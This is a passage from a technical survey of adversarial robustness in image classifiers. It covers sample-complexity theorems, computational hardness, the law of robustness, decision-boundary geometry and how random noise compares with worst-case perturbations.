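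Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class that contains a robust rule, but for which no number of examples guarantees that a learner restricted to the class will find one. They built it by combining simpler classes. In each of these, many points have the correct label $+1$ and neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Each rule wrongly assigns $-1$ to a few points inside some of these neighbourhoods, and no two rules make an error at the same point, so the VC dimension is only 1. The learner can check a rule against the neighbourhoods of its training examples, but it cannot tell whether the rule makes errors near the points it has not seen.

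A majority vote of any three different rules gives the correct label everywhere, because no two rules share a hidden point. Theorists call a learner that outputs such a vote "improper", because the vote need not be a rule in the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with $v$.

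Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential growth. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved a linear bound for problems where a perfectly robust rule exists. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, gave a different proof and also settled the case where even the best rule makes errors. When a perfectly robust rule exists, the number of examples needed for an adversarial risk of at most $\eta$, with probability $1-\delta$, is at most of order

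$$\frac{v + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

This matches ordinary learning up to a constant factor, whatever changes the adversary may make.

#### How the proof works

Hanneke and Shaeiri train a robust rule on each subset of the training examples and combine the rules by vote. To estimate how often the vote fails on new inputs, they leave out each training example in turn and count the left-out examples that the vote of the rules trained without them gets wrong under attack. Let $q$ be this count, and for each of these examples choose one altered input that the vote gets wrong.

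At least half of the rules trained without a given example must err on its altered input. The rules that err come from at least a quarter of all subsets, so at least one subset in 16 produces a rule that errs on $q/5$ or more of the altered inputs.

But each rule is right on every altered version of the examples in its own training subset. It can err on a particular set of $q/5$ altered inputs only if its subset left out all of the matching examples, and only a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do so. The vote could therefore fail on $q$ left-out examples only if the rules produced a huge variety of error patterns. A class with VC dimension $v$ can produce at most about $(eq/v)^v$ patterns on $q$ points, which is too few once $q$ exceeds $60v$. So the vote fails on at most $60v$ of the left-out examples, however many there are.

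The argument uses one altered input per example, so it makes no difference how many changes the adversary can choose from.

#### Why the two results do not conflict

Schmidt's group studied one family of distributions, pairs of distant, round Gaussian clouds, which is an unusually easy problem. The 2026 theorems cover the worst distribution. Linear classifiers in 3,072 dimensions have a VC dimension of 3,073, so on some distributions even ordinary learning needs thousands of examples. In the Gaussian problem, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs at most a few tens. Robustness can therefore make an easy problem harder without raising the number of examples needed in the worst case.

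Neither result determines how many images CIFAR-10 would need. A network with millions of parameters typically has a VC dimension in the millions, so 50,000 images are too few for the worst-case bound to guarantee anything. Other general guarantees are just as weak in high dimensions. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) assumes only that the probability of each class varies smoothly with the input and is rarely close to one half. It splits the excess adversarial risk into two parts. The first shrinks with more data, while the second depends on the radius and, in the worst case, remains even if the learner knows the distribution. In a typical case with 3,072 dimensions, the first part shrinks like $n^{-2/3074}$, so 50,000 examples reduce it by less than 1%.

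The 2026 learners also rely on exact adversarial training, which finds the rule in the class with the fewest errors over all allowed changes to the training examples. In practice, adversarial training only approximates this. Montasser proved that a learner that relies on such a routine may have to run it as many as $2^{v+1}-1$ times, even with unlimited data. In ordinary learning, a vote of three trained rules is enough.

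### Problems where computation is the obstacle

Bubeck and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If a known list of candidates includes a robust classifier, a learner can test every candidate on the training data and keep the most robust one. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The Gaussian problem of Schmidt's group has about $2^d$ candidates, so the learner needs about $d$ examples, but testing every candidate takes time exponential in $d$.

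They then constructed a task for which a much faster method seems impossible. It starts from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and a secret subspace of a few dimensions. Inside that subspace, each class has its own distribution, and the two are far apart. Both match the Gaussian in many of their moments, including the mean, the variance and some higher moments. Anyone who knows the subspace can classify inputs robustly by looking only at those directions, and the classes can be far enough apart to withstand perturbations of any fixed Euclidean radius. An ordinary learner can quickly find a linear rule that also separates the classes, but small changes to the input defeat it.

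The hardness proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through queries that return the average of some quantity over the data, with a small error. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, both fit this description. Because the moments match, an average reveals almost nothing unless the quantity being averaged already depends on roughly the right directions, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions to try. Bubeck and colleagues proved that such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that is robust at even a small radius, although the number of examples that contains enough information to find one is only polynomial in $d$.

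The proof does not cover methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, though Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), describes a task for which a robust classifier is hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A classifier exists for this task that withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

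These results prove that computational hardness can be the only obstacle to learning a robust classifier, but they don't prove that it is the obstacle for photographs. Both tasks were designed so that the robust features are hidden, and nothing suggests that a cat's shape is similarly hidden in natural images.

#### Efficient robust learning for Gaussian inputs

When inputs are exactly Gaussian, requiring robustness need not make learning much harder. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) consider classifiers with a boundary profile of at most $K$, meaning that for every distance $r$, an input lies within $r$ of the decision boundary with probability at most $Kr$. For a single flat boundary, $K$ does not depend on the dimension $d$, while for convex regions it can grow like $d^{1/4}$.

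Their algorithm competes with the most accurate classifier of this kind, even when no classifier fits the labels perfectly. Its error rate is at most $\gamma$ higher, and the probability that an input lies within $r$ of its boundary is of order $Kr$. When $Kr$ is at most of order $\gamma$, the running time is about

$$d^{\,K^2/\gamma^2},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms that have to be accurate but not robust.

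An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies inputs by whether the polynomial's value is above a threshold. The resulting classifier can be accurate and still have a decision boundary close to most inputs. One could penalise polynomials whose value varies widely within distance $r$ of an input, but computing that variation exactly is intractable in general. Lange and colleagues avoid this computation by adding an extra variable $a$ to the polynomial. The polynomial's value at $a = r$ is an upper estimate of the values within distance $r$, and its value at $a = -r$ is a lower estimate. For these estimates to be valid, the polynomial must change at least as fast with $a$ as it does with the input in any direction, which the algorithm can enforce efficiently.

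"Efficient" has a limited meaning here, because getting the total adversarial risk within order $Kr$ of the best achievable error takes about $d^{1/r^2}$ steps. For $d = 3072$ and $r = 0.1$, which is small compared with the typical input length of 55, that is $3072^{100} \approx 10^{349}$ steps before counting the omitted factors. The theorem does not contradict the 2018 hardness results, because the inputs in those tasks only resemble Gaussian data.

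### Model size and the law of robustness

A learner with enough data and computing power could still fail because its model is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a trade-off between a model's size and its smoothness. The theorem concerns a function $f$ that outputs a number, fitted to labels between $-1$ and $1$. It uses these quantities:

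- $n$ is the number of training examples, and $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input.
- $p$ is the number of parameters that training can adjust.
- The Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the steepest slope of $f$ anywhere, or the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\|x - x'\|_2$ for all pairs of inputs.
- The noise level $s^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known. Even the best possible prediction has this mean squared error on new data.

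If $f$ has a mean squared training error of $s^2 - \tau$ or less, for some $\tau > 0$, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. An error below the noise level means that $f$ has fitted some of the random variation in its training labels.

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images of dimension $d = 3072$, so $nd = 153.6$ million. For a model with $p$ parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 55 with one parameter per image, about 12 with a million parameters, and 1 with about 154 million. When inputs have a length of about 1, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 means that changing the label requires a change about as long as the input itself. A Lipschitz constant of 55 guarantees only that changes shorter than about 0.018 cannot take the output from 1 to 0.

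The proof fixes one function and asks how likely it is to fit random labels. Suppose the labels are $+1$ or $-1$ at random and $f$ must match all of them. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs:

$$\Pr\big[|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. A smooth function can therefore rarely reach both $+1$ and $-1$, and the probability that it matches all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2$, which rearranges to the law.

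About $nd$ parameters are also enough to fit the training data smoothly. If the inputs are well separated, one can store each training input with its label and place a smooth bump there whose height matches the label. This function fits the data perfectly, but it outputs zero far from the training inputs, so it does not generalize to new ones.

The law is also weaker than its name suggests. A function can be steep in a few places and flat around most inputs, so a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that most inputs are vulnerable. The law does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise.

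#### Whether 154 million applies to CIFAR-10

Isoperimetry in 3,072 dimensions requires the data to vary by a similarly small amount in every direction, and natural images don't meet this condition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the variation within a CIFAR-10 class is equivalent to about ten equally important directions. The law also allows mixtures with one component per class, but even a single class fails the condition by a wide margin unless $c$ is very large.

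Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing $d$ with a smaller effective dimension, and they call the resulting estimates highly speculative. For MNIST, they use an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks that existed by 2021 had at most about a billion.

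*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the isoperimetry premise and requires only that inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The bound then weakens from $\sqrt{nd/p}$ to $\sqrt{n/p}$, so a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires only about 50,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. That many may not be enough, because a bound that covers every distribution will be weak for some of them. But Wu and colleagues note that models with about a million parameters can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, which is hard to reconcile with a strict need for 154 million.

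They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size. For CIFAR-10 this is $50{,}000^{1/3072} \approx 1.004$, so it rules out practically nothing.

#### Extending the law to classifiers

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that if a classifier fits its training data better than any model in its class can fit the true distribution, this average distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ when $p$ is at least $n$, so a large average distance again requires about $nd$ parameters. The basic theorem covers finite collections of classifiers. For ordinary networks, the paper uses a related measure, the average strength of the network's score divided by its Lipschitz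 constant.

Unlike the original law, this one concerns typical inputs, but it still assumes isoperimetry. For any classifier that assigns each label to a substantial fraction of inputs, isoperimetry already limits the average distance to order $1/\sqrt{d}$, however many parameters the classifier has. The new law therefore adds a useful limit mainly for mixtures, where each class can form its own well-separated component. The paper mentions the extension to mixtures only briefly.

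Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They used attacks to estimate the average distance to the boundary, which grew with width and then levelled off. The growth is in the direction the law predicts, but the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, so they provide little evidence about accurate classifiers.

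### What gradient descent finds

Even a model large enough to represent a robust classifier may learn a fragile one. For example, suppose a linear model is trained on data where every input in class $y = \pm 1$ is $y \cdot (1, 0.05, \ldots, 0.05)$, with one strong feature and 3,072 weak ones. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, every example pushes the weights in the same direction, so they stay proportional to $(1, 0.05, \ldots, 0.05)$.

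With weights of exactly that size, the score of a correctly labelled input is $1 + 3072 \times 0.05^2 = 8.68$. A change of $\varepsilon$ to every feature can lower the score by $\varepsilon(1 + 3072 \times 0.05) = 154.6\,\varepsilon$, so a change slightly above 0.056 can flip the label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any change below 1. Both classifiers fit the data perfectly, and more training would not move gradient descent from one to the other.

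In Euclidean distance, however, the boundary that gradient descent finds is the more robust of the two. It is 2.95 from every input, while the strong-feature boundary is 1 away. For linear models, then, gradient descent leads to more robustness in Euclidean distance but less in another norm.

With neural networks, gradient descent can fail to produce robustness even to small Euclidean changes. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that this happens when two-layer networks are trained with very small steps on some datasets whose inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, although robust networks that fit the same data exist. Gradient descent still tends towards a large margin in these networks, but the margin is measured relative to the size of the weights rather than as a distance between inputs.

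Too little data, as well as the training method, can keep a network from learning a robust classifier. When Gilmer's group trained an ellipsoid network on a million examples, it did not learn a perfect classifier, but it did with unlimited fresh data.

Researchers have not settled whether gradient descent is generally biased towards fragile networks. Von Berg and colleagues cite work by Li and co-authors in which it tended to find classifiers with few separate decision regions. Inputs to such classifiers may also lie farther from the decision boundary.

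### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric account of what training gets wrong. They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from an image of uniformly random pixel values and adjust the image until the network is confident enough. They then measure the dimensionality of the samples with the participation ratio,

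$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and $d$ if it is equal in all of them.

The first test used a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. A second measure estimated dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours.

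| Measure | Images the network confidently assigns to a class | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | at least 500 | about 20 |

On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network, compared with about 20 for natural images. Most of the sampled images look like noise to a person. CLIP gave similar results for a string of gibberish and for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom".

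Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because such a set fills so much of image space that every image is close to it. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and found this across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell to about 250 in the most robust ones. The few classes with the lowest ratios, such as deer at 80 in one network, produced some recognisable pictures.

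#### Cause or correlation

The test on 18 networks shows a correlation, part of which may come from the sampling method. Uniform random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change to the noise makes a network confident, the resulting samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly all of its dimensions. For a robust network, the search has to change the image much more, which replaces the noise with structure. A high participation ratio may therefore largely be another sign of sensitivity to small changes rather than an independent cause of it.

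The fixed confidence threshold is another difficulty. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident about test images they label correctly, so a 90% threshold excludes most ordinary images for these networks. It does not do so for standard networks, which are often at least 95% confident.

The comparison with people is also uneven. The network's set contains every input it confidently labels, but the human set contains only photographs from a dataset and omits the drawings, distorted pictures and noisy images that people also recognise.

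The only causal argument in the paper is a mathematical model in which the set is an ellipsoid with a random centre. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the longest change that the 8/255 bound allows. The model shows that dimension can affect distance, but not that it brings errors close enough to explain adversarial examples.

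A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional sets without using adversarial examples, then check whether they became more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce this dimension.

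## Random noise compared with the worst direction

Most images lie very close to ones that an ordinary network mislabels, yet the network usually labels randomly altered images correctly. This is mostly because a small change causes an error only if it moves the image towards the mislabelled ones, and in thousands of dimensions a random change is almost entirely perpendicular to that direction.

### The flat-boundary formula

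Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance $r$ from an image, with errors on the far side. Let $u$ be the unit vector pointing from the image straight toward the boundary. A change $\delta$ to the image causes an error exactly when $\delta \cdot u$, its component in that direction, exceeds $r$. An adversary can make the whole change in that direction, so a change of length just above $r$ is enough.

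Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number spreads its length over all $d$ dimensions. Its total length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but its component along $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $d$ is. Only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length counts, or 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The error rate in noise is $\mu = \Pr[\delta \cdot u > r] = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, so

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

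Ford and colleagues give an example with a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. In three dimensions, noise with the same $\sigma$ would have a typical length of only 0.17, usually too short to reach the boundary.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves the $\sqrt{d}$ gap for linear classifiers and illustrates adversarial weakness with a toy problem. Each square image contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical class and darker by $a$ in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can therefore label every image correctly from the sum of its pixels, without detecting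 the line's direction.

For images of 32 × 32 pixels with $a = 0.005$ (slightly more than one brightness step out of 255), darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by just over 0.005 changes the label, because the 1,024 small changes add up. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.069$ typically changes each pixel about 14 times as much, but the increases and decreases mostly cancel in the sum, so the classifier mislabels only 1% of the noisy copies.

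The cancellation depends on the pixels changing independently. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the $\sqrt{d}$ gap to sparse and correlated noise, but its result for linear classifiers assumes that the weights point in a random direction. Without that assumption, correlated noise can line up with the worst direction. In the toy problem, for example, a slight dimming of the whole picture is the change an adversary would choose.

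### Noise that is partly chosen

For semi-random noise, Fawzi and colleagues, in their 2016 paper, draw a random subspace of dimension $m$ and let the adversary choose the best change within it. For a flat boundary, the best direction is the projection of $u$ onto the subspace. A random subspace captures about $m/d$ of the squared length of $u$, so the projection has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$. The adversary therefore needs a change of length

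$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

With $d = 3072$ and $r = 0.23$, this gives:

| Dimensions open to the adversary | Share of all dimensions | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | about 13 |
| 31 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 307 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 3,072 | 100% | 0.23 |

The figure for one dimension is only a rough estimate, because the distance to the boundary varies widely among random lines. About a third of them reach the boundary within a distance of 13, in one direction or the other. The estimate becomes more precise as $m$ grows.

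Because of the square root, an adversary who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the minimum, which may still be too small for a person to notice. Fawzi's group tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. With 1% of the dimensions, the average change needed was 10.4 to 11.0 times the minimum, close to the predicted 10.

In another demonstration, the adversary could add only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various sizes and positions. These combinations formed a non-random subspace with about one dimension for every 228 in the image. It still contained a change, invisible to a person, that made the network classify the image as "pineapple".

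A defence can also make an attack partly random. Before classifying each input, some defences pass it through a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps. The model draws random numbers, so the best direction of attack differs from run to run. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attribute part of the apparent robustness of these defences to the angle between the attack's direction and the best direction for the run being tested. They recount that the first evaluation of one such defence found 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Better attacks reduced this to about 46%, and holding the random numbers fixed reduced it to 16.8%.

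### How flat the boundary has to be

Real decision boundaries are curved, and curvature can close or widen the gap between the effects of random noise and noise in the worst direction. If errors surrounded the image at distance $r$, any noise longer than $r$ would cause an error. If the only errors were in a tiny isolated region, random noise would almost never land in it, however close it was.

Fawzi's group proved that the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule survives if the boundary between each relevant pair of classes is flat enough. To define curvature, take each point on the boundary and find the largest ball on either side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball. If

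$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

then the change needed is, with high probability, between about 0.9 and 1.5 times $r\sqrt{d/m}$ when $m$ is large. The correction factor $\zeta$ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as $m$ grows. For small $m$, the range is wider.

The factor $m/d$ appears because the change is mostly sideways, along the boundary. When the adversary moves a distance $s$ sideways, a boundary with radius of curvature $R$ bends by about $s^2/2R$. With $s \approx r\sqrt{d/m}$, the bend is small compared with $r$ only if $R$ is much larger than $rd/2m$. In the CIFAR-10 example, the condition requires a radius of at least 115 when $m = 31$ and at least 3,500 when $m = 1$, but no two images can be more than 55 apart.

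This condition is strict, and nobody has verified it directly for a large network. Fawzi's group drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks and found the boundaries nearly flat there, except at points where several classes meet. For one of the networks, the curvature in the slice was low enough for the condition to hold when $m$ was 0.1% of $d$, but the boundary could curve more in directions outside the slice.

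Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature in all directions at once for CIFAR-10 networks. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. They also found 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close to a test image, with the distance rising only slowly from one direction to the next.

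The networks' boundaries must bend considerably along the directions that attacks use, because flat boundaries could not produce this pattern. Once a search has used the direction that points straight at a flat boundary, all the remaining perpendicular directions run parallel to that boundary. With one flat boundary for each of the nine wrong labels, the search would end after at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found much less curvature within random subspaces, which may be why the formula for flat boundaries works as well as it does for noise. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther away and made them flatter.

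### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. The formula predicts that the nearest error lies at a distance of 2.33 times that level. They compared this prediction with the distance to the closest error that a standard attack could find within a distance of 1.

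For most images, the measured distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. The attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter than measured.

The formula is less reliable for individual images. In the CIFAR-10 example where noise with $\sigma = 0.04$ produced the label "frog" 0.21% of the time, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.115, and the search found one at 0.159. (Ford and colleagues give the prediction as 0.081, which would fit an error rate of about 2%.) For a photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that label at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at it succeeded at 0.189. Other wrong labels can be much closer than the one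 whose error rate was measured. An attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

#### Distances from noisy images

A related result holds for boundaries of any shape, because it rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a network mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This limit applies to the noisy copies, and the original image could in principle be farther from any error. All five networks that Ford's group measured were close to the limit, so they could not become much more robust around noisy images without mislabeling fewer of them.

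Even with $\sigma = 0.6$, where noise obscures most of the picture, a median distance of 5 requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$. Current training methods produce much higher error rates. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Because the two kinds of robustness are linked, testing a proposed defence in random noise is also an easy way to check it. Ford's group tested several published ImageNet defences that later turned out only to hide errors from the usual attacks, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

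#### Where the prediction fails

An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern. It withstood small attacks in the maximum norm, but in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, its accuracy fell to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

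Training can also move average and worst-case robustness in opposite directions. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with a penalty on internal units that respond mainly to one class. On a small version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, the penalty raised average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%, but it made the networks easier to attack. This doesn't strictly contradict the formula, because the formula links noise to Euclidean distance and the attacks were bounded in maximum norm. Still, a gain in average robustness is not reliable evidence of a gain in worst-case robustness.

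### Why random sampling misses nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that random noise is a very poor way to detect adversarial weakness. Their basic theorem also assumes a flat boundary at distance $r$. If the noise is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius $R \ge r$ around the image, it causes an error with probability at most

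$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With 3,072 dimensions and noise five times as long as the distance to the boundary, the probability that a random sample causes an error is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$, so no feasible number of samples would reveal one.

Even in a simple problem, a classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise but vulnerable to an adversary. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between the centres. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of each ball's volume lies very close to the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, so the classifier errs on at most two inputs in a million. An adversary can change the classifier's label for almost every input by moving it a distance of 0.1, while random noise of that length causes an error at most once in about 30,000 tries.

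Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to separate pairs of classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, and also tested two standard ImageNet networks. In their attack, they moved each image in the direction that increased the network's loss fastest and recorded the shortest length, up to 5, that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random changes on every image for which the attack had succeeded, at several multiples of the attack's length. The random columns in the table give the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error. Apart from the ImageNet rows, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

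| Test images | Dimensions | Fooled by the attack | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
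| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the classifier on about nine images in ten, but random changes up to five times as long as the adversarial ones caused misclassification in only 2.57% of those images. Random noise was least effective on ImageNet, as the theorem would suggest, since ImageNet has by far the most dimensions.

### How the two findings fit together

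Ford's group found that errors in noise predict adversarial examples, while Sutton's group found that random sampling fails to reveal them. The flat-boundary formula accounts for both, because the two groups used noise of very different lengths. In 3,072 dimensions, it gives these error rates:

| Noise length, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary | Error rate | Errors expected in 2,000 samples |
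|---|---|---|
| 5 | about $10^{-28}$ | practically none |
| 10 | 0.0000015% | 0.00003 |
| 15 | 0.011% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.28% | 6 |
| 24 | 1% | 21 |
| 55 | 16% | 320 |

Sutton and colleagues sampled at multiples of up to 10, where errors are too rare to find. Ford and colleagues raised the noise until 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified, which takes a multiple of about 24. They then used the formula to estimate the distance to an error much closer to the image than any of their samples. Random noise can therefore indicate that an image is vulnerable, but only if the noise is long enough and the boundary is close to flat. It almost never produces the small adversarial change itself.

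The exponential decline in Sutton's theorem also depends on keeping the total length of the noise fixed as the number of dimensions grows. If the noise per pixel stays fixed, the total length grows like $\sqrt{d}$, and the error rate no longer falls with dimension. This limits Sutton and colleagues' argument that methods relying on random samples, such as randomized smoothing, need exponentially many of them. The argument holds only for noise whose total length does not grow with the dimension.

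The experiments also produced more random errors than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow. With random noise ten times the attack's length, 2,000 samples should almost never include an error, yet they did for about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. This is probably because the attack tried only one direction, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

Two of the examples support this explanation. For a picture of a cat, the attack caused an error with a perturbation of length 1.94, and random noise of length 19.41 caused 83 errors in 2,000 tries. From that error rate, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.61, less than a third of the attack's length. For a picture of an aeroplane, the attack needed a perturbation of length 0.39, and random noise of length 3.92 caused 4 errors in 2,000 tries, which suggests a distance of about 0.20.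 If the boundaries near these pictures are roughly flat, both pictures have errors closer than the ones the attack found.

#### When random errors stop being rare

Sutton and colleagues describe one case in which the contrast between random noise and the worst direction disappears. The two classes are the halves of a ball of radius 1, with no space between them. In high dimensions, a typical input is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from the boundary, or 0.018 when $d = 3072$. Random noise of length 1 has a component of about the same size perpendicular to the boundary, so it changes the label about 25% of the time, regardless of dimension. Moving each half 0.1 away from the boundary reduces that rate to less than one in ten million.

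Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss adversarial weakness because of the margin between the data and the boundary. Without the margin, the $\sqrt{d}$ gap in length remains, since the noise is about 55 times as long as the change an adversary typically needs to reach the boundary. But random errors are common at that ratio, as the last row of the table shows.

#### Training on random noise

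The two groups also disagree about whether training on random noise helps. Ford's group found that it moderately increased the distance to the nearest error. Sutton's group found that it did little to reduce the share of images on which an attack could fool the classifier, and that training on heavy noise substantially reduced accuracy.

Part of the difference comes from what Sutton and colleagues measured. They counted an image as fooled if any change of length 5 or less made the network mislabel it, so an error could move much farther from the image, within that limit, without affecting the count. When they trained their bird-and-cat network on noise of length up to 32, the average length of a successful attack grew from 0.37 to 0.95, while accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 85.2% to 78.6%. For aeroplanes and cars, the average length barely changed. The increase for birds and cats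 may overstate the benefit, because a less accurate network mislabels more of the images near its boundary, and the average excludes those images.

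## Robustness to most perturbations instead of all

Random noise rarely reaches the errors near an image, so a classifier may be safe enough for ordinary use even if it can't withstand every small change. Probabilistic robustness makes this idea precise. Choose a distribution of perturbations $\delta$ within the radius, such as uniform noise in a ball. The probabilistic robustness of an image $x$ is then

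$$\Pr_{\delta}[h(x+\delta) = c(x)].$$

The correct label is always the original image's, as in the corrupted-instance definition.

Averaging this probability over all images hides how the failures are spread. One classifier might fail on 1% of the perturbations of every image, and another on every perturbation of 1% of the images. Both average 99%. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore set a tolerance $\rho$ and count an image as a failure only if more than that share of its perturbations cause an error:

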